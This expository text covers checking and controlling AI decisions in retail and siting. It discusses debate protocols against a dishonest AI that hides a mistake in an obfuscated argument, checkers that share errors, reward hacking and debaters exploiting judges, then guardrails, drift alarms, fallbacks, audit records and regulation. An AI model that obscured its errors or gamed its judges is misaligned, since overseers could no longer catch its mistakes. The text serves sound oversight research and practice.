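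A long argument also lets a dishonest system hide a mistake. Suppose the demand forecast for site A covers five regions, each with five counties, each with five districts. One of the 125 district forecasts includes a housing estate that nobody will build, and the case for A fails without that estate. Training on thousands of old forecasts lets the checker recognize that the total is too high, but it can't identify which district forecast is wrong. It has to guess at each level, so it has a 1 in 125 chance of leading the judge to the mistake. Otherwise, the judge finds a sound district forecast and rules for the siting system.

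This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by siding with a checker that reports a mistake without locating it, because a dishonest checker could make the same complaint about a correct forecast. Sampling a few districts herself probably won't help either, because all 125 are right in a correct forecast and 124 are right in one with a single mistake.

Mathematics has a cleaner example, because a computer can quickly establish that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest system could claim that the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Both systems can determine that one of these two claims about factors is false, but not which one.

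Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people about physics questions. A debater with a wrong answer would choose a related claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After several such choices, the argument probably included some false claims that made the wrong answer easy to defend, but the debater didn't know which claims were false. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to rule correctly.

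An earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the AI write out its full reasoning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a fixed number of human judgments is then enough to check the reasoning, however long it is. But the AI must be able to produce reasoning that careful people could check in full, which rules out tacit judgments.

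### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, doesn't require the checker to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the system making the case the prover and the checker the estimator. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives probabilities for which of them are true. The prover then picks one part and declares the estimate for it too low or too high. They repeat the process on that part until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Apart from a scaling factor that grows at each stage, the prover's reward is

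direction × (result − estimate),

where the direction is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the result is 1 if the part holds up and 0 if it doesn't. At the last stage, the result is the person's judgment. Before that, it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of parts, so an estimator that contradicts itself loses reward.

In the housing estate example, the estimator can resist a false case without locating the flaw. It can estimate that exactly one of the five regional forecasts is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. Each region then has an 80% chance of being right, although the whole forecast is certainly wrong. A prover that can't locate the mistake can only pick a region at random. If it claims that 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 the fifth time, so on average it gains nothing.

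If all the forecasts are right and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities, an honest prover says 80% is too low and gains 0.2 every time. But if the prover had split the forecast into 125 districts at once, the estimator could have given each a 99.2% chance of being right. The prover would then have gained only 0.008, so a correct argument would earn barely more than a false one.

The stability condition rules out such splits. A split is stable with factor s if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an s × ε chance of changing. For example, s is 125 if all 125 districts have to be right, but 3 if the case needs only demand, cost and risk to hold.

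A case built on many weak cues can be easier to check than a chain of strict steps. Suppose the company agrees that A is the better site if more than half of the 300 cues favour it, and 200 do. At least 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so s is only 4. This works only if people can state the cues and agree on how to combine them. The siting network's cues don't meet that condition, because the effect of each depends on the others.

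Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward if it can answer every part and its split is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computation. But in the proof, the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each extra part in a split, so a split must have few parts. The guarantee against dishonesty is an average over many questions, so it gives less assurance to a company deciding on a single lease. The method also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, so the company could miss a good site. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which the current version fixes with a new definition of stability.

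### A simpler protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the need for probability estimates. The siting system splits its claim into parts and states which are true. The checker calculates s from the structure of the argument. If s exceeds an agreed limit, the siting system loses at once. Otherwise the checker draws one part at random, with odds that depend on the same structure, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges the last one.

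| What the conclusion needs | s | Minimum chance that the draw picks a false part, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, cost and risk all hold | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| More than half of 300 cues favour A, and the siting system claims 200 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| More than half of 99 cues favour A, and the siting system claims 50 | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 125 district forecasts are right | 125 | 1 in 125 |

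If an argument has d stages with s parts each, the chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/s^d. With two stages of four parts, that is 1 in 16, and 47 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. The housing estate argument has three stages of five parts, so the minimum is 1 in 125. The company would need 373 runs for the same 95% chance, which is more work than checking every district. The protocol can't make such an argument easy to verify, but it allows the company to refuse it.

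The new guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each system, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgments has to grow in proportion to s^d under any protocol that uses people only as a source of answers. All of this assumes that the person judges the last step correctly, so it doesn't help the manager if that step is "this county will keep growing".

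### What happens with real models

The papers on these two protocols contain proofs but no experiments. Researchers have tested simpler debates on real models, with mixed results.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered coding or logic problems and a weaker model judged the answers. Adding a critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it recognised wrong answers better than the unaided judge did, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so long exchanges may be a waste of money. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but a company could easily run the same test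 on old decisions before relying on a second AI.

People also seem to benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consulting a single AI that argued for one side didn't help. The improvement is real, but 57.6% is still a poor score, since random guessing would get 50%. Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

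Debate can also be part of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on AI feedback. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. The judging experiments all used questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about a lease whose result nobody will know for years.

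### Checkers that share the same errors

A checker is useless against a mistake that it makes too. Suppose a siting system wrongly accepts 10% of bad sites and its checker wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of bad sites. In general, the share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to about 2.5%. The checker then misses about one in four of the bad sites that the siting system accepts, instead of one in 20.

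Measured correlations are often higher than that. The evidence closest to business forecasting comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. By the effective-cases formula, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The three models are fairly old, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

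Adding more checkers helps less than a company might expect. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

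Using a checker from a different supplier isn't a reliable fix either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels of mixed model families still did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using both the models' answers and simple classifiers that read their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. With the models' own answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

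Their paper also offers a test that doesn't need outcomes. An auditor asks both systems, separately, whether site A will cost less to run than site B, and then whether B will cost less than A. If both systems accept both claims, they share at least one error, and she knows this without waiting ten years. Suppose both systems accept the false claim in ten of 100 such pairs. If they also accept the true claim in six of those ten, she will catch those six. In the other four, they reject the true claim, which looks the same to her as correct agreement. Systems trained to be consistent will make mostly hidden errors like these four, so finding no contradictions is only mildly reassuring.

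A checker with different evidence, such as a landlord's flood records or another retailer's delivery times, will probably be more useful than a different model reading the same files. The company can also test both systems with planted mistakes, as it would test human reviewers. If both miss 8 of 40 mistakes like the unbuilt housing estate, their agreement on a new site isn't a good enough reason to sign the lease.

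## Limits, monitoring, records and legal duties

A company can limit the damage from a bad decision without anyone understanding the decision, even when neither people nor a second AI can reliably tell good decisions from bad ones. It can cap what the system may order or charge, and switch to something simpler when the system's forecasts start to go wrong.

### Fixed limits and what they cost

A guardrail is a fixed limit on what the system may do, whatever it predicts. A shop might let its software change a price by at most 20% a day, order at most 250 units of a product, or spend at most 50,000 a week. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce such a limit, and an auditor can test it by feeding in a decision that exceeds it.

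Tight limits can be expensive. The shop loses 6 for each unit of unmet demand and 2 for each leftover, and it can tell a quiet season from a busy one. It orders 137.5 units for a quiet season and 187.5 for a busy one, at an average cost of 37.5. If a manager caps every order at 160, the average cost of a quiet season stays the same, but that of a busy season rises to 98. The average over both kinds of season is about 68, not much better than the 75 it would be if the shop couldn't tell them apart.

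A cap of 250 costs nothing in these seasons and protects against large errors. If a misplaced decimal point turned 187.5 into 1,875, the shop would end up with about 1,700 unsold units and lose 3,400 without the cap. With the cap, it would have about 75 left over and lose 150.

The wider cap also costs the shop money when the system is right to order more. If a festival raises demand to 400 and the system predicts it, the cap leaves 150 units of demand unmet and costs the shop 900. The shop could instead hold any order above 250 until a person approves it. That person needs to know whether there is a festival, but not the right quantity. This works if holds are rare enough for her to check each one properly.

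Some limits have less obvious drawbacks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list the rules that constrain Zara's clearance prices. A price can't go back up during the sale. Products of the same kind that started at the same price always get the same markdown, and a group that started at €19.95 can never become cheaper than one that started at €14.95. These rules prevent some price reversals that customers would find odd, but the ban on price rises also means that a mistaken discount can't be undone during the sale.

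A company such as Zalando can estimate what its guardrails cost by relaxing them on a random sample of products and storing both what the system proposed and what the guardrails allowed.

### Two pricing failures

In 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains how he worked out the cause by watching the page. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the other set its own at 1.270589 times the new price. Eisen's guess is that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered. Each round multiplied both prices by

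0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to pass $23 million. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23.

Both rules were explicit, and each makes some sense by itself. A backtest that held the rival's price fixed would have shown no fault in either. A limit on daily changes would not have been enough either. With increases capped at 10% a day, the price of the more expensive copy could still have risen from $135 to about $17,000 in those 51 days. The sellers needed a ceiling on the price itself. A ceiling of five times the price of the cheapest used copy, or about $178, would have stopped the climb on its second day.

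The opposite failure, setting prices too low, did far more harm because customers bought the goods. On the evening of 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusted sellers' prices to keep them competitive, cut prices on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blames a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts, but Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported on the same day that the cause was still unclear. The faulty prices lasted about an hour. Go2Games, a video games retailer, shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59.

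Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite losses of up to £100,000 for small sellers, which may be too high. Digital Trends' *Christmas comes early for UK Amazon shoppers* quotes one seller who received 1,600 orders and whose highest guess at the value of the stock was £100,000. Amazon then cancelled most of the affected orders. Fortune puts the largest losses at about $30,000.

A floor of 70% of the usual price would have cut Go2Games's shortfall from about £10,800 to at most £3,300, even if every customer had still bought. The seller would have to enforce that floor outside the repricing tool, because a fault in the tool could also disable any floor inside it. A delay before dispatch also helps. One seller said it was still possible to cancel orders that weren't due for urgent shipping.

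### When every order makes the same mistake

The penny prices hit many businesses at once because they all used the same tool. One company's products can fail together in the same way. Suppose a guardrail lets the system overstock each of 10,000 products by at most 50 units, and each surplus unit loses 2. If the system makes that mistake on a random 5% of products, the company loses about 50,000, and bad luck will rarely push the figure above 55,000. But if a wrong holiday date inflates every order, the loss is

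10,000 × 50 × 2 = 1,000,000,

and no order has broken its limit.

The company therefore also needs to limit its total exposure, which is what it would lose if all its current decisions were wrong in the same direction. A limit of 75,000 surplus units across all products would hold the loss to 150,000. Nobody can measure the surplus before the goods fail to sell, but the company can count how many more units the system orders than a simple rule would.

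The count should include goods the company has already bought. If the limit applied only to each week's orders, the system could add 75,000 surplus units a week, and after four weeks the potential loss would be 600,000. Separate totals for each supplier and product category are also useful, because a surplus of 75,000 units spread over the whole shop is less dangerous than 75,000 tubs of ice cream before a cold summer. Price cuts also need a total limit, because a 10% cut that looks harmless on one product could cost a tenth of the week's revenue if applied to every product.

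A total limit will sometimes block correct orders. Almost every order should rise before Christmas, so the simple rule used for comparison has to allow for the season. When the limit blocks orders, somebody should find the cause before raising the limit.

### Detecting that the world has changed

A guardrail can stay silent while the system's forecasts slowly get worse. To catch this, a company can use a cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each week, the company subtracts the forecast from actual demand and divides the result by the usual standard deviation of such errors. Call this zₜ. Starting from zero, it then calculates

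Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary errors from accumulating, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect.

For example, let k be 0.5 and h be 4, and suppose the errors over six weeks are 0.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.0. The sum goes 0, 0.9, 1.5, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.7, so the alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no single error would have looked alarming. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falling demand. Each sum discards old errors whenever it returns to zero, whereas the Basel count of exceptions covers a fixed 250 days.

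A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table shows this for a one-sided alarm with k at 0.5, assuming weekly errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms for one product group | False alarms a year across 1,000 groups | Average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 336 weeks | About 155 | 8 weeks |
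| 5 | 930 weeks | About 56 | 10 weeks |
| 9 | 52,000 weeks | About 1 | 18 weeks |

A shift of one standard deviation is large enough to cut the coverage of a 90% quantile to 61%, as the new fashion did. A company that accepted only one false alarm a year would typically keep ordering from those quantiles for more than four months before an alarm revealed the shift.

Combining products can shorten the delay. If demand for four similar products shifts together but their weekly errors are otherwise independent, the shift in their average error is twice as large relative to the noise. With h at 5, the alarm takes about four weeks instead of ten. But combining products can hide errors in opposite directions, as it did with the soup and the costumes.

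If engineers recalculated the usual size of the errors each time they retrained the network, a slow decline in accuracy would never raise an alarm, because the baseline would worsen along with the network. They should keep judging new versions by the errors the company accepted when it first approved the system.

Nobody can score a forecast made 13 weeks ahead until 13 weeks have passed. If the alarm then takes another eight weeks to go off, the company has placed 21 weeks of bad orders. In the meantime, it can watch for missing or unusual inputs, changes in the average order, a growing gap between the system's orders and a simple rule's, and early signs of demand such as page views. It can also track how often a guardrail stops orders. If that rate suddenly rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50, something has changed, even if sales aren't known yet.

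These signs are weaker evidence than forecast errors. Inputs can change harmlessly, as when the company opens shops in a new region. Customers can also tire of a style while every input looks normal. So an unusual input is a reason to investigate, but normal inputs don't show that the system still works.

### Falling back to a simple policy

A shop can't stop ordering while engineers investigate an alarm, so it needs a fallback policy ready. This could order stock using a readable rule based on recent average sales and keep each price at the last one a person approved. The fallback should use separate software and share as few data feeds as possible with the main policy, or one fault could disable both.

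Switching isn't always right. If the network is receiving corrupted promotion data, a rule that doesn't use promotions will probably do better. If a port has closed, a rule based on past sales may do worse than the network, which receives the longer delivery times. The company should decide in advance which alarms switch the policy automatically and which alert a person.

The company should also rehearse switching to its fallback and back again, and time the switch. An unused fallback may rely on last year's product list, or the only employee with permission to activate it may be on holiday. RepricerExpress had kept the prices that sellers originally loaded, so it had something to go back to. But at 11.08 that night, three hours after the fault, it was still restoring them, and it was not largely finished until early the next morning. A rehearsal would have shown how long this would take.

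Rehearsals are fairly cheap. If the network earns 3% more than the fallback, running the whole company on the fallback for one week a year costs about 0.06% of annual profit. A company with a permanent holdout already runs its old policy on some products every day, which keeps the software working. But the holdout doesn't show whether suppliers and warehouses could cope if the other 95% of products switched at once.

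### Records that let an auditor rerun a decision

To investigate a bad decision, an auditor needs to know exactly what the system received and did. The company has to store this when the system makes the decision, because staff later correct databases and engineers replace models. The table shows what the company might store for one order, with invented figures.

| Record | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
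|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the system received them | Total stock of 350, no promotion | Somebody may later correct the stock figure |
| Model version and settings | Version 41 | Retraining changes the weights |
| Forecast | Demand of 480 over 12 days | She can score it separately from the order |
| Proposed action | Order 210 | It shows what the system would have done without limits |
| Limits in force | At most 200 | Managers may change the limits later |
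| Override | A buyer cut the order to 180 after news from the supplier | It shows who changed the decision and why |
| Final action | Order 180 | She can compare it with the delivery and the invoice |

An ordering network's records take little storage. At a million decisions a week, each with 190 four-byte input numbers, the inputs take up about 40 gigabytes a year. Each saved version of a network with a billion four-byte weights adds about four gigabytes.

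With these records, the auditor can load version 41, feed it the same inputs and see whether it proposes 210. If it does, the record of that step is probably accurate. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or somebody has altered it. A match doesn't show why the network proposed 210 or whether 210 was a good order. But she can use the same records to run a counterfactual check.

Language models are harder to rerun, because their answers vary and a supplier may withdraw a model the company has used. The company should therefore store the full text the model received, the results of any tools it used, and its complete reply. Running a newer model on the same text won't show what the withdrawn one would have done.

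Current logging practice seems to fall short. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for matters such as privacy and fairness. Developers commonly logged model accuracy, but not fairness measures or the Shapley values behind an explanation. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. Public projects may differ from companies' private systems, and only 22 people answered the accompanying survey. Still, the researchers chose projects that had shown concern for these matters, so typical projects may log even less.

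### How American regulators want banks to check models

Bank regulators have the most developed approach to having models checked by people who did not build them. The Federal Reserve issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The document replaced guidance from 2011.

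The regulators' central idea is "effective challenge", in which objective experts look for a model's faults and get the bank to fix them. The experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. A retailer could copy this by giving the job to a team that doesn't report to the head of pricing. Under the guidance, internal auditors generally check whether the experts' work is rigorous, without repeating it.

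Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need it sooner, the regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validation includes examining the model's design and comparing its outputs with what happened. For some models, the regulators accept that comparing them with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory, so banks could use networks that nobody can fully explain. The same principles apply to a vendor's model when the vendor won't reveal the code. The regulators also advise banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, much as a total exposure limit covers the combined risk from orders.

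The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That exclusion would probably cover the two multipliers used to price the fly textbook, so a retailer that borrows the guidance should drop the exclusion.

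The revised guidance covers ordinary neural networks but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision, said that the three agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic systems. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Under it, examiners may judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure and how much the system can do without a person, instead of by how advanced it is. The textbook's price illustrates why this is the better test. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

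According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC suggests that banks monitor rare harmful events as well as average performance. For their more consequential systems, banks may also test how they would suspend the system and recover. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, and the OCC says it doesn't intend to require banks to add up their AI risk across different uses. A retailer should add up this risk, since 10,000 modest errors can cost it a million.

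### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties of oversight and record-keeping only on systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties don't apply yet. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

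Keeping records for six months is not long enough for some of the decisions that companies now leave to software. A fashion retailer may wait longer than that to learn whether the stock it ordered sold, and it takes years to learn whether a warehouse was a good investment. A company should keep its records until it has seen the outcome. Article 12 also requires the recording of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which may be much less than an auditor needs to rerun a decision.

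The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They will apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

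Most inventory, pricing and logistics systems will still be exempt after those dates, with exceptions that depend on how a system affects people. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Ordering stock and setting shop prices are not on the list.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
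|---|---|
| Orders stock for shops | No |
| Sets retail prices | No |
| Sets individuals' prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Plans delivery routes | Generally no |
| Assigns deliveries to drivers according to their individual behaviour | Probably, as an employment use |
| Stops a warehouse robot from hitting people | Possibly, depending on the product and its safety law |

The robot's case depends on whether the software is a "safety component", a term the 2026 regulation narrows. One of the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, excludes software intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. Software that only finds the robot a faster route would therefore not count, even inside a machine that has to meet safety rules.

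Some parts of the Act apply to systems that are not high-risk. A company that uses AI to order stock must take measures to help its staff understand AI, a duty that the 2026 regulation softened but kept. A chatbot that negotiates prices with customers must make clear that it is an AI, because the postponement didn't cover that rule. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An unusually high price alone would rarely break that ban, but a pricing system that singled out people in financial distress and pressured them into ruinous purchases might.
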